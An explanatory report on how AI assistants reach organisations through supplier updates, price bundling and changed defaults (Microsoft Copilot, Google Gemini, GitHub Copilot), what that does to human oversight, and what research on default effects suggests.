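# Human oversight when AI is switched on by software update rather than chosen

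## What is lost when nobody decides to adopt an AI tool?

Most offices rent their email, document, meeting and chat software by subscription. The programs and much of the data sit on the supplier's computers, and the supplier changes the programs every few weeks without the customer ordering or installing anything. Since about 2023, many of these changes have added generative AI, which is software that drafts, summarises and answers questions in ordinary language. A *bundled assistant* is an AI feature that reaches an organisation this way, inside software it already uses. It differs from *shadow AI*, which refers to AI tools that staff use for work without their employer's approval. With a bundled assistant, the employer has a contract with the supplier and usually some means of control, but nobody may ever have decided to adopt the assistant.

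The controls are in the organisation's *tenant*, its own area within a supplier's cloud service. Microsoft, for example, creates a tenant when an organisation buys a Microsoft 365 subscription. An *administrator* manages the tenant's settings, accounts and permissions. Large companies have a team for this, while in a small company the administrator may be the office manager or a contractor who works there once a month. If no administrator has recorded a choice, the setting is *unconfigured* and the supplier's default applies. A *default-on* feature is active unless somebody turns it off. The *opt-out window* is the time between the supplier's notice and the date the feature turns on.

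For example, Microsoft (2025) announced in a notice revised in June 2026 that it would resume automatically installing the app for its assistant, Copilot, on eligible devices that already had the Microsoft 365 desktop programs. According to Microsoft's help pages, the installation runs in the background and does not interrupt the user. Administrators can opt out, and customers in the European Economic Area are excluded.

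An AI tool that arrives by software update puts both human oversight and informed use in doubt. *Human oversight* means that people can notice, understand, correct and stop what an AI system does, and have the authority and time to do so. *Informed use* means using an assistant while knowing that it is AI, what data it reads, how it tends to fail and when not to rely on it.

### An accounts office after an update

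In a hypothetical but realistic example, an accounts office with 40 staff keeps the books for small firms and receives most of their invoices by email. One Monday, after a software update, a short summary appears above each long message, and a panel beside each attached invoice lists the supplier, the amount and the due date. The administrator, an office manager with other work to do, had received the software supplier's notice five weeks earlier, among several dozen others. By Wednesday, some of the clerks are copying amounts from the panel instead of opening the invoice.

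Suppose the panel handles ordinary invoices well but misreads credit notes, so a refund sometimes looks like a bill. Who in the office would find out, and what could they do about it?

### What an ordinary adoption leaves behind

If the office had bought the same tool, somebody would have had to say what it was for. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for organisations to document a system's intended purposes, its users and their expectations, and its assumed limits. If the documented purpose of the panel is to help clerks find invoices, a colleague can later point out that a clerk who pays from the panel is using it for something else. Without a stated purpose, the colleague has nothing to compare the clerk's use with.

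A risk assessment turns the purpose into a list of things to watch. The same tool can need different lists for different uses. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption*, for example, contrasts drafting marketing emails with assessing job applications. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, which binds Australian federal agencies, an agency starts assessing any use within the policy's scope at the design stage. It must finish the assessment and apply the agreed remedies before deployment.

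The next step is a pilot, a trial with some of the staff. The UK's Department for Business and Trade ran one for Microsoft 365 Copilot, combining weekly usage data with a diary in which participants recorded what they used it for, how accurate it was and how much time it saved. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that the department gave out 1,000 licences from October to December 2024, mostly to volunteers, and found that quality and accuracy varied significantly with the task. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that some tasks took longer than they would have without it. The figures are uncertain because only 32% responded to the diary and most participants were volunteers, and the models have changed a good deal since. But a department that has run such a trial knows which tasks to distrust the tool on. In the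 accounts office, a fortnight's trial with four clerks might well have turned up the credit notes.

Training passes that knowledge on to the people who did not take part. Under the Australian guidance, anyone using or overseeing a system should understand its capabilities, its failure points and when to intervene.

When an AI tool has a named owner, a clerk who spots a misread credit note knows whom to tell. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* makes the owner of each AI use within scope accountable for assessing it, monitoring it and rechecking the assessment when required. The agency's register records the owner's name and email address, the purpose of the use, the risk before and after remedies, and the date of the last assessment, so an outsider reading the entry two years later could find the right person to contact.

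At sign-off, the last step in the process, somebody with authority weighs the expected harm against the benefit, as NIST's *Manage* recommends, and decides whether to deploy the tool. NIST makes executive leadership responsible for that decision. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises a proposal by the policy scholar Ben Green to rely less on individual overseers and more on institutions, which would have to justify and evaluate a system and submit it to democratic review. If Green is right that people checking outputs are a weak safeguard, most of the real oversight happens at sign-off, and a tool that arrives by software update skips that step.

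Few small firms seem to do all this. *Getting the foundations right for responsible AI in small businesses* (Vido, 2026) reports that 85% of small and medium-sized firms in a survey had no formal policy on AI use. The survey comes from MYOB, the accounting-software supplier that employs Vido, but the figure is easy to believe. In a 40-person office, the realistic alternative to getting an AI tool through an update is that a manager sees a demonstration and buys a subscription. Even that decision means at least one person knows the tool is there, had a reason for wanting it and will get the complaints.

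### What an organisation can still do afterwards

When a feature arrives by update, the customer takes none of these steps. The supplier may have tested the feature thoroughly, but it cannot have tested it on this office's credit notes.

Some of the loss is easy to repair. The office can name an owner in an afternoon. It can also write down a purpose, which NIST's framework provides for by having organisations re-evaluate the business use of systems they already run. But a purpose written in the third month is likely to describe whatever the clerks have got used to doing. The office can train the clerks late too, though they will then have to unlearn habits.

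A late risk assessment is worth having, and Australian agencies have until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing uses they have not yet assessed. But an assessment then comes too late for messages the software has already summarised and invoices clerks have already paid. *Microsoft resumes default Copilot app installs on business PCs*, a trade commentary from Collab365 Spaces, describes the loss as one of time, because teams could set task boundaries, data rules and review habits while the app waited for an explicit rollout decision.

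The pilot is the hardest step to recover. Once all 40 people have the panel, nobody can measure how many errors they made without it, unless the office happened to keep records. If the product lets an administrator switch the panel off for half the staff, the office can still compare the two groups. An official of GovRAMP, a security programme for suppliers to US state and local governments, explained in StateTech's *State and Local Security Leaders Share How They Handle Vendor AI Use* (2026) that some suppliers offer only on or off, while others let administrators enable AI for one agency and not another.

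A manager can still sign off on an AI tool after a software update has switched it on. By then, however, the manager is deciding whether to take away something colleagues already use, rather than whether to start using it, and whoever wants it removed has to make the case.

Even good procedures need an event to trigger them. The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy* calls for a data protection assessment where users are "introducing an AI tool into an existing business process". Read literally, that leaves room to argue that no user introduced a tool that arrived by update. Australian agencies must assess a new AI use during the design phase, but an agency that receives an update has no design phase. The Australian rules still come closer to covering updates than the DWP policy does, because agencies must also revise an assessment after a material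 change in a use. However, agencies are only advised to monitor changes the vendor makes, and without monitoring they may never learn that there was a change. GovRAMP addresses this by counting the addition of generative AI to a product as a significant change, which triggers a notice to participating agencies.

Some bundled features fall outside such processes by design. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* excludes incidental uses, which may include off-the-shelf software with AI grammar checks or AI-assisted search. That seems sensible, because assessing every spelling suggestion would leave an agency too little time to assess anything properly. But a use comes into scope if, among other things, the AI is designed to use personal data or its failure could do more than insignificant harm. A tool that reads everyone's email could plausibly qualify, but someone has to notice the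 tool before the agency can check whether it does.

### The conditions for effective oversight

Missing paperwork would matter little if careful staff could oversee an assistant without it. Whether they can depends on what oversight requires. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

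- *Causal power*: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would help.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other people's interests.

On this account, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and the degree required depends on the setting, so an overseer in an accounts office need not meet the standard of one in a hospital.

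A clerk in the invented office has some causal power. She can ignore the panel and type the figure from the invoice, which is enough for a single payment. She probably cannot turn the panel off. If she reports the credit notes to a mailbox that nobody reads, she has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, an action that only seems to influence the system.

The clerk's epistemic access has suffered most. Nobody has told her how the panel fails, and she may not know that it is AI. Self-control and intentions depend more on the job than on how the tool arrived, but the arrival has some effect on them. Nobody planned for the tool, so nobody set aside time to check its output. Sterz and colleagues also warn of role conflict, where one person both uses a system to get work done and guards against its faults. A clerk with a daily quota of invoices faces this conflict.

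Other writers include preparation in the definition of oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as a deliberate activity that "does not arise incidentally". An organisation has to designate people, train them and give them a place in its structure. By that standard the accounts office has no oversight, even though its clerks are conscientious. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) sets a stricter test. An overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor and intervene, and must also stand outside the normal chain of decisions, so a clerk who approves every invoice is part of the process and not an overseer. Gaube and colleagues allow one person to be both user and overseer, which suits a small office better, since a firm of 40 will not hire someone to watch an invoice panel. This disagreement matters little when a tool arrives by update,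 because both definitions require preparation that the update does not provide.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish correcting single outputs as they appear from watching for patterns over days or weeks. The credit-note fault shows why an office needs both. Each clerk might see one odd figure a month and fix it. Only someone who collected the odd figures would see that they were all credit notes, and nobody has that job unless somebody creates it.

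The EU's AI Act sets similar conditions for human oversight. Article 14 requires the provider, which supplies a system, to equip the people whom the *deployer*, the organisation using it, assigns to oversee it. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The article covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which would not ordinarily include an invoice panel. Sterz and colleagues match the powers to override and stop with causal power and self-control, and the requirements about understanding with epistemic access; they find little in the text that corresponds to intentions. The article also refers to people "to whom human oversight is assigned", so it assumes that someone has appointed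 an overseer, a step left out when an update switches the tool on.

These arguments are mostly conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues say that working out which practical factors serve which condition will in some cases take considerable empirical research. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) offers indirect evidence. Participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had one. But the choice concerned what to do during the task, so we can only guess whether people feel the same about a tool their employer never chose. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it.

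### A button, unasked output and an agent

"The AI is on by default" can describe three quite different situations, and the conditions for oversight fare differently in each.

The mildest case is a tool that does nothing until somebody presses a button. Collab365 Spaces' *SharePoint Copilot preview shifts to opt-out in June* describes Microsoft's plan to start showing licensed users a floating Copilot button in June 2026 across SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and internal web pages, unless the tenant or site had opted out. Anyone who presses the button knows that a tool is at work and has chosen it for that task, which restores a small part of the missing decision. But pressing it teaches them little about how the tool fails.

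The accounts office got AI summaries it hadn't asked for. When the clerk opens a message, the summary is already there, and she reads it before she can decide whether to. Sterz and colleagues discuss evidence that seeing a system's answer first pulls a person's own judgement towards it. One remedy they mention is to show the output only after the person has made up her mind. Because the summary sits above the message, the clerk can't work in that order unless somebody changes the display.

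An *agent* can take actions itself, such as sending the reply, posting the invoice to the ledger or scheduling the payment. If a later update gave the office's panel that ability, a clerk who used to catch a misread credit note before paying would have to stop the payment on its way or catch the error afterwards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system's behaviour as it happens and halt or reverse its actions, and that both are hard to ensure with agents. Under both the Australian guidance and Article 14, oversight should grow with a system's autonomy. A default can raise that autonomy overnight without any change in oversight, so the accounts office's panel could go from writing summaries to making payments while the office still had the same 40 people, the same part-time administrator and no owner for the tool.

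## How does an assistant arrive without a decision?

The accounts office got its panel through an ordinary software update. Suppliers also install new apps on people's computers, add AI to subscriptions that customers already pay for, change what happens when a setting is left blank, and replace the model (the trained program that produces an assistant's answers) behind an existing feature. Since January 2025, Google, Microsoft and GitHub have between them used all of these routes with paying business customers, and a customer who did nothing usually ended up with the new AI. The routes differ in the steps needed to refuse the AI and in who had the chance to do so.

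### Automatic installation

Microsoft announced, postponed, paused and restarted the automatic installation of its Copilot app over nine months. It posted notice MC1152323 on 12 September 2025 in the Message Center, a noticeboard on the website where administrators manage their organization's Microsoft 365 account. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot will be automatically installed on 365 Clients in October* (2025), installation was due to begin that October, and administrators could opt out on the site where they manage the Microsoft 365 desktop programs. The plan already exempted the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), so an office in Dublin would not get the app automatically, but one in London would unless its administrator opted out.

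The start date slipped to December. In March 2026, Windows Latest (2026) reported that Microsoft had "temporarily disabled" the automatic installation. Existing copies stayed installed, and administrators could still deploy the app themselves. So for about three months, organisations without the app got it only if they chose to. Windows Latest linked the pause to criticism of how hard Microsoft was pushing Copilot, but that seems to be a guess, since the wording it quoted from Microsoft includes no reason.

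Microsoft revised the notice three times in June 2026, on the 2nd, the 4th and the 15th. The final version scheduled the rollout from mid-June to mid-July, on the same terms as before. These revisions make it hard to say how long the opt-out window was. An administrator who had followed the notice from the start had nine months' warning, but one who read in March that the installation had been called off, and stopped paying attention, might have had two weeks or less.

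According to TechRadar, the app is a renamed version of the Microsoft 365 app, which people used to find and open their files. Microsoft told administrators that computers which already had the app would show no visible change. The renamed app also offers AI, which Windows Latest says people can use to summarise documents, create presentations and search their organisation's cloud storage. Somebody still has to open the app and ask for something, so automatic installation is closer to the SharePoint button than to the summaries that the accounts clerks never asked for. But staff may find the app before anybody has told them what they may use it for.

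### Adding AI to the subscription

Google took a different route in January 2025 by changing its pricing. Until then, customers of Google Workspace, its set of email, document and meeting programs, had to buy an add-on to get the assistant Gemini. The Business Standard plan cost $12 per user per month on an annual contract, or $32 with the Gemini Business add-on, according to ITPro's *Google Workspace is getting a Gemini makeover*. Google dropped the add-on, included Gemini in the plan and raised the plan's price to $14.

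At those prices, a 40-person office paid $480 a month without Gemini or $1,280 with it before the change, and $560 with it afterwards. In most small firms somebody has to approve an extra $800 a month, and that person will probably ask what the money is for. An extra $80 on a renewal looks like an ordinary price rise. An office that already had the add-on saved $720 a month. But for an office that had considered Gemini and decided against it, the change reversed that decision and raised the monthly price by $2 per person.

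The bundle also put AI into many places at once. Google lists drafting help and summaries of email threads among the features of its business plans, and some plans also include meeting notes and chat summaries. An organisation would have needed several assessments to cover all of these, because a wrong summary of a customer's email and a wrong record of a disciplinary meeting do different kinds of harm. No single switch turns off the whole bundle, since turning off the Gemini app leaves the AI features in the other programs on.

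Existing customers got the features before they began paying the new price. New customers paid it from 16 January 2025, existing customers with more than ten licences from 17 March, and those with ten or fewer no earlier than 7 July. Customers on annual contracts kept their old price until renewal. Since Google had added the features at the start of the year, a firm with eight staff could have had Gemini for about six months before its bill changed. If the firm reviewed its software only when the price changed, it would not have reviewed Gemini until then.

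### A change in what a blank setting means

Customers can see when Microsoft installs an app or Google changes a price. It is harder to notice when a supplier leaves a customer's settings unchanged but changes how it interprets the blank ones. The clearest example comes from GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts code for programmers to work on together. Its coding assistant is also called Copilot. Few accounts offices use it, but any office product with unconfigured settings could change in the same way.

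A large GitHub customer has an *enterprise* account, which contains one or more *organisations*, such as the company's divisions. GitHub lets the enterprise's administrators set most Copilot policies first. They can turn a feature on or off for everyone, or let each organisation decide.

In November 2025, GitHub fixed a fault in this arrangement that had let some organisations turn a feature on for themselves when their enterprise had left the policy unconfigured. After the fix, an unconfigured policy kept the feature off, because GitHub wanted policies to stay restricted "unless the enterprise admin explicitly enables or delegates the policy". It made an exception for organisations that had already turned a feature on this way, because switching it off would have disrupted their work.

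Even then, not every Copilot feature required an administrator to turn it on. In the same month, GitHub (2025) gave administrators their first switch for agent mode, which lets Copilot carry out multi-step tasks inside a programmer's editor. Every user already had agent mode before administrators could turn it off, and GitHub again wanted to avoid disruption, so it set the switch to Enabled by default.

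GitHub reversed the general rule in 2026, beginning with the choice of model. Copilot offers models from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In February, individual subscribers began to receive new models without having to visit their settings. GitHub's *Simplified Copilot model enablement experience for individual users* (2026) describes this change as a way to reduce friction. Business customers still had to turn on each new model manually. In late July, GitHub announced in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* a single policy, on by default, that would apply to every unconfigured model.

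For the first 28 days, administrators could change the new policy, but it had no effect. It took effect on 26 August, and unconfigured models became available to users wherever nobody had turned the policy off. GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* adds that enforcement reached different customers on different days up to 1 September.

GitHub announced on 24 September that it would enable Copilot features by default from 22 October, which gave administrators 28 days to choose a setting, according to Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026). They could choose Enabled, Disabled or "Let organizations decide", and Enabled applied if they chose nothing.

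| What the administrator has recorded | Policies under the November 2025 rule | Models from 26 August 2026 | Features from 22 October 2026, as scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabled | On | On | On |
| Disabled | Off | Off | Off |
| Nothing, and nobody has changed the new global default | Off | On | On |
| Nothing, but an administrator has set the global default to Disabled | Off (no global default existed) | Off | Off |
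| Nothing, and GitHub excludes the item from the default | Off | Off | Preview features stay off until somebody opts in |

The change affected only blank settings. Under the old rule, a blank setting kept a feature off, so an administrator who wanted it off had little reason to record that choice. Another administrator might have left the same setting blank because she had never opened the page. GitHub can't tell from the blank settings which of them wanted the feature off, and the new rule turns it on for both. The administrator who relied on the blank was following a rule that GitHub had restored less than a year earlier.

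A new model is a slightly different case, since nobody can record a choice about it before it exists. GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models* confirms that every new model starts unconfigured. Leaving the global default on therefore amounts to approving future models in advance. A company might reasonably want that, because it saves an administrator from approving a model every few weeks, but a company that never opened the settings page has given the same approval unintentionally.

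GitHub seems to have recognized the difficulty. In its August announcement, it said it was considering making the global policy an explicit decision and removing the state in which a model follows the default. Each policy would then reflect "an explicit, intentional choice rather than an inferred one". That would be an improvement, provided the features stay off until the administrator chooses.

### What GitHub left out of the default

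Some models never turn on by default, whatever the global policy. GitHub excludes:

- models it has not yet fully released;
- open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, such as DeepSeek and Kimi K3;
- models that its data retention agreement does not cover, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5;
- models that would break a customer's own restriction to those that keep data in a chosen region or meet the US government's FedRAMP security standard.

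The exclusions still applied in November 2026. When GitHub (2026) added Claude Fable 5.2 to Copilot, business customers did not get it until an administrator turned it on, because the model requires data retention. GitHub attached no such condition to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it added the same week.

Whether a customer must make a choice about a released model therefore depends mostly on the model's data-handling terms and how its developer distributes it. Both are sensible things for GitHub to check once for all its customers, but it can't check whether a model suits a particular customer's work. A model with excellent data terms could arrive switched on and still be bad at the one task a team uses it for.

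The default covers a wide range of features, with narrower exclusions. Digital Matters lists preview features among the exclusions, along with a setting that stores a programmer's local sessions in the cloud. The default applies to Copilot's code reviews and its use of MCP servers, which are connections to tools and data outside the code. In *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22*, Convective singles out these connections as the setting with the most reach and the one it would never leave to a default. Convective sells help with such settings, so it has an interest in raising alarm, but its judgement seems right because a new connection can change what the assistant can read and do, whereas a new model changes the quality of its answers.

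The date when the change to features took effect is less certain. Makhana Mornings' *GitHub Copilot’s defaults need a deliberate decision* (2026) described 22 October as the start of a gradual change, and found that GitHub's documentation still listed the feature policy as inactive on that day. An administrator who relied on the announced date could have checked the account on 23 October, found nothing different, and wrongly concluded that the change did not affect the company.

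### Defaults inside a tool people already use

GitHub also changed two defaults that affect existing Copilot users. It announced both changes on 28 August, to take effect on or after 28 September (GitHub, 2026).

The smaller change concerned how much effort Copilot puts into reviewing code. Many customers had this setting on "Default". As with the blank policies, the label would stay the same while its meaning changed, in this case from a light review to a "Balanced" one. Customers who preferred the light review had to select it by name before the date.

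The larger change merged three products: Copilot's chat on the GitHub website, its chat in the mobile app, and its cloud agent, which carries out programming tasks on GitHub's computers. One policy would replace their separate policies, and the merged product would be on by default. Website chats would move to the agent's existing format, and GitHub would keep them for the life of the account instead of 28 days. People who used only the chat would therefore get an agent and a much longer chat history without asking for either. An administrator could refuse, but the organisation would then lose Copilot on the website and in the mobile app.

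A merger like this makes refusal harder in the same way as Google's bundle. An office that could once take the chat without the agent now has to accept or refuse them together, and few administrators will want to remove a tool that people use every day because of an addition they may never use.

GitHub did at least promise to respect administrators' recorded choices about individual models and features, but such choices do not always last at other companies. In August 2026, Microsoft told administrators that two existing controls would stop restricting Copilot Chat in its mobile app, so some users would regain access those controls had blocked.

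### A different model behind the same feature

A feature can also keep its name, button and settings while the supplier changes the model behind it. KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements* lists ten models that GitHub is removing from Copilot between 16 November and 18 December 2026. For example, GitHub removed Claude Opus 4.8 on 16 November, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the suggested replacement, and will remove Gemini 3.8 Flash on 14 December in favour of Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

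If the global default is on, the replacement appears in users' lists automatically, unless an administrator has disabled that particular model. If the default is off, the replacement doesn't appear until an administrator enables it, and people who relied on the old model find it gone. KBY Technologies points out that this puts the work on the most careful customers, since the companies that turned the default off probably did so to review each model first. They can still do this, but only by a date that GitHub chose. GitHub published its latest notices between 13 and 17 November, so a team that depends on a model leaving on 14 December has about four weeks to test a successor.

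Most suggested replacements come from the same developer as the model they replace, but the default can also bring in a developer the customer has never considered. Digital Matters reports that the August policy turned on Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's xAI, for organisations that had never changed their settings. If a company had approved Copilot a year earlier after looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, its approval would now extend to xAI's model.

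A change of model matters for oversight because what people have learned about a tool's mistakes applies to a particular model. Suppose the clerks in the accounts office have learned that the panel misreads credit notes. The supplier then installs a better model, which reads credit notes correctly but sometimes confuses the invoice date with the due date. The panel makes fewer errors overall, but the clerks are still looking for misread credit notes instead of confused dates. Pilot results go out of date in the same way, so the UK business department's findings about which tasks Copilot did badly in late 2024 are a poor guide to its performance now.

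Programmers who use Copilot can usually see the name of the model they have chosen and notice when it disappears, but their view is incomplete. In Copilot's Auto mode, GitHub chooses the model for each request. Claude Opus 5 is no longer on the list that users pick from, but GitHub has kept it as a fallback. KBY Technologies takes this to mean that it may still answer when the chosen model declines a request. An office worker who gets a summary at the top of an email typically sees no model name.

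### Who hears about the change

All three suppliers addressed their notices to administrators. Google was the most direct. It promised to email a customer's primary administrators at least 30 days before a price change, and to show a notice to senior and billing administrators when they signed in to manage the account. But these notices were about price, and a billing administrator who learns that the plan will cost $2 more has no particular reason to ask how well Gemini summarises email.

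Microsoft's Message Center informs the people who manage the software if they read it, but it shows only the current version of each notice. An administrator who opened MC1152323 in late June 2026 would have found the new dates, but not the original wording from September or the text of the March pause. Merill's archive, an independent site, keeps all six versions, so people can still reconstruct the sequence. An office that might later need to show what its supplier told it, and when, would have to save its own copies.

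GitHub relies more on administrators to check for changes themselves. It recommends that they follow its documentation and its changelog, a public blog that lists product changes. For the October change, it also put a banner on the policy page with a count of the customer's unconfigured policies. The count was useful because neither the announcement nor the documentation listed every feature that would turn on. But administrators saw it only if they opened the policy page, and those who seldom open it are the most likely to have unconfigured policies. The timing of the earlier window for models can't have helped either, because it ran from late July to 26 August, when many European offices are short of staff.

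None of these channels reaches the people who will use the assistant. Microsoft advised administrators to inform users before the Copilot app arrived, "to avoid surprises and improve adoption", but left the decision to them. In a company with a communications team, staff may well get a clear message a week ahead. In the accounts office, the notice reached only the office manager, and the clerks learned about the panel when it appeared beside their invoices.

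## How much do defaults change what organisations and staff do?

An administrator who read the notices in time could have refused many of the changes that Microsoft, Google and GitHub made. How many administrators do refuse depends partly on how strongly people stick to defaults, which researchers have measured for decades in decisions such as saving for retirement and donating organs. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports two well-known results. When new employees were enrolled in a retirement plan by default, 86% participated, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. In an experiment on organ donation, 82% of participants chose to donate when donation was the default, compared with 42% when the default was not to donate.

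The organ donation experiment also had a group with no default, whose members had to choose for themselves, and 79% of them chose to donate. Making donation the default raised that share by only three percentage points, while making refusal the default lowered it by 37.

For a bundled assistant, the equivalent of the 79% is the share of administrators who would turn it on if the supplier required them to choose. GitHub has said it is considering such a requirement. Until a supplier introduces one, the number of customers who have an assistant switched on is a poor guide to how many wanted it.

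### Why people keep a default

Researchers usually give three explanations for why people keep defaults. The first is that changing a default takes time and attention, while keeping it takes none. The second is that people treat a default as advice, because they assume that whoever set it had a reason. The third is that people judge the alternatives against what they already have, so leaving the default feels like a loss, and people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size.

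All three could apply to the retirement plan. An employee who opts out has to fill in a form, go against what the employer seems to recommend, and give up a pension that already feels like their own.

### How strong the effect is

The main estimate comes from *When and why defaults influence decisions*, in which Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, a default shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, an article for general readers in Behavioral Scientist, the researchers describe this as people choosing the preselected one of two options 27% more often. They seem to mean 27 percentage points, since an effect of 0.68 would raise an option's share from half to roughly three-quarters. But the results varied a great deal. Most of the studies found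 that the default worked, and several did not.

A dispute that began in 2022 cast doubt on averages of this kind. It concerned *nudges*, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Examples include defaults, reminders and smaller plates. Mertens and co-authors had combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. However, journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published studies tends to be too high.

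Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data using several models of how results go unpublished, giving most weight to those that best predicted the published results. The average effect fell to 0.04. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got average effects between −0.01 and 0.08.

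Neither reanalysis shows that defaults do nothing. In a separate analysis of nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, Maier and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the odds were about three to one in favour of an effect. Szaszi and colleagues exempt defaults from their scepticism, but they cite Jachimowicz and colleagues for this, so it is not independent support.

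Critics also disputed whether an average means much when the nudges differ so widely. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, made this objection soon after the reanalyses appeared, and Maier and his co-authors accepted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the variety is an important issue. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that 91% of the published estimates are positive, while the correction models assume that true effects spread evenly on both sides of the average. To reconcile the two, the models have to infer many unpublished studies in which the nudge backfired. But the published results would look much the same if few nudges backfired, most did very little and some worked very well, so the data alone cannot show which explanation is right.

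It seems unlikely that there are many hidden cases of defaults backfiring, because it is hard to see why preselecting an option would often drive people away from it. Replication Index's corrected estimate for positive results is 0.37. It excludes nudges that backfired, so it is a better guide to how well successful nudges work than to whether a new one will succeed.

| Analysis | What it averages | Average effect in standard deviations (95% interval) |
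|---|---|---|
| Jachimowicz and colleagues | Defaults only | 0.68 (0.53 to 0.83) |
| Mertens and co-authors | All nudges, uncorrected | 0.43 (0.38 to 0.48) |
| Maier and colleagues | All nudges, corrected | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| Maier and colleagues | Changes to the structure of a choice, corrected | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Maier and colleagues | The same, using only the most precise estimates | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
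| Replication Index | Positive results only, corrected | 0.37 (0.14 to 0.60) |

Defaults probably steer people more than most nudges do, but 0.68 is likely to be too high for a new setting. *The Limits of Defaults* also notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the early studies did. Much of this research concerns decisions unlike those made about office software. In *Framing the Default*, for example, Chandrashekar and Fillon (2024) asked 1,072 people to make imaginary decisions about work and health, such as choosing between two job opportunities. An administrator makes a real decision for other people about a product that keeps changing.

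### Why an administrator leaves the setting alone

People in experiments on defaults generally know that they have a choice. The office manager in the accounts office received the notice about the invoice panel among several dozen others and may never have opened it. If so, the panel turned on because she did not know there was anything to decide, and not because of advice or a fear of loss. This could make defaults stronger in practice than in experiments, and a correction for publication bias would not account for that difference.

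For an administrator who reads the notice, most of the work of changing a default is deciding whether to change it. She has to find out what the feature does, which staff it would affect and whether any of them want it. She can skip this work by leaving the default in place. A large company may have someone whose job includes such checks. A contractor who visits a small office once a month would probably have to bill for the time and explain the charge to the client.

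The default may also look like advice from people who know the product well. This is a reasonable assumption, because a supplier has usually tested a feature and can see problems across thousands of customers, but the supplier also gains when more people use it. GitHub holds back certain models, which may strengthen this impression, since an administrator could infer that GitHub has vetted the others for her company's work, which it cannot do.

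Losing the feature matters more once it is on, because the clerks will not miss a panel they have never seen. Refusing it is therefore harder after the switch-on date, even if the steps on the settings page are identical.

A clearer notice may not reduce the effect of a default as much as one would hope. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026, reports that people are about as susceptible to a nudge whether or not they are told about it. Whether they already wanted the option does make a difference. An administrator who distrusts AI is therefore fairly likely to switch the panel off once she knows about it, while one who is mildly curious will probably leave it on. A notice is still worth sending because an administrator can't make a choice she doesn't know about.

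### Why a clerk goes along with it

The clerks face a different default. Nobody offered them the setting, so they choose only whether to use what appears on the screen, and which option is easier depends on the feature. The panel shows the amount beside the attachment, so reading the panel is quicker than opening the invoice. A button such as the one Microsoft planned for SharePoint makes using the AI an extra step, and a busy clerk may never press it. Both features are on by default for the administrator, but the panel could affect every invoice and the button almost none.

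The panel also looks as if the employer had approved it. A clerk who pastes an invoice into a chatbot on her own phone knows that nobody at work has checked the chatbot. When the panel appears in the program her employer told her to use, she can reasonably suppose that someone tried it first. In the accounts office nobody did, but she can't tell that from the screen, because the panel would look the same if the firm had run a careful trial.

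In the first week, the clerk compares the panel with her old routine and may see it as clutter. By the third month she may rely on it to meet her daily quota, and opening every invoice again would feel like extra work, even though she used to do it. Her reluctance to lose what she is used to can therefore lead her to ignore the panel at first and to keep it later.

All of this extends the general theory to a case the studies of defaults did not test. The point about apparent approval seems the most likely to hold, because staff have good reason to trust their employer's software in most other respects. The effect of effort is easier to check, since a supplier can count how often people open an attachment.

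### Whether people use an assistant they are given

An assistant can stay switched on for years without many people using it. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) measured use of Microsoft 365 Copilot in a field experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, which ran from September 2023 to October 2024.

Copilot was new, and each firm could buy no more than 300 licences. Each firm that joined the experiment agreed to assign at least 50 of them at random, and recruited at least two workers for each of those licences. Workers who did not get a licence kept using their existing software. For six months, the researchers compared the two groups using logs from Microsoft's programs, which showed when people read email, attended meetings and edited documents. Firms did not require anyone to use Copilot for particular tasks.

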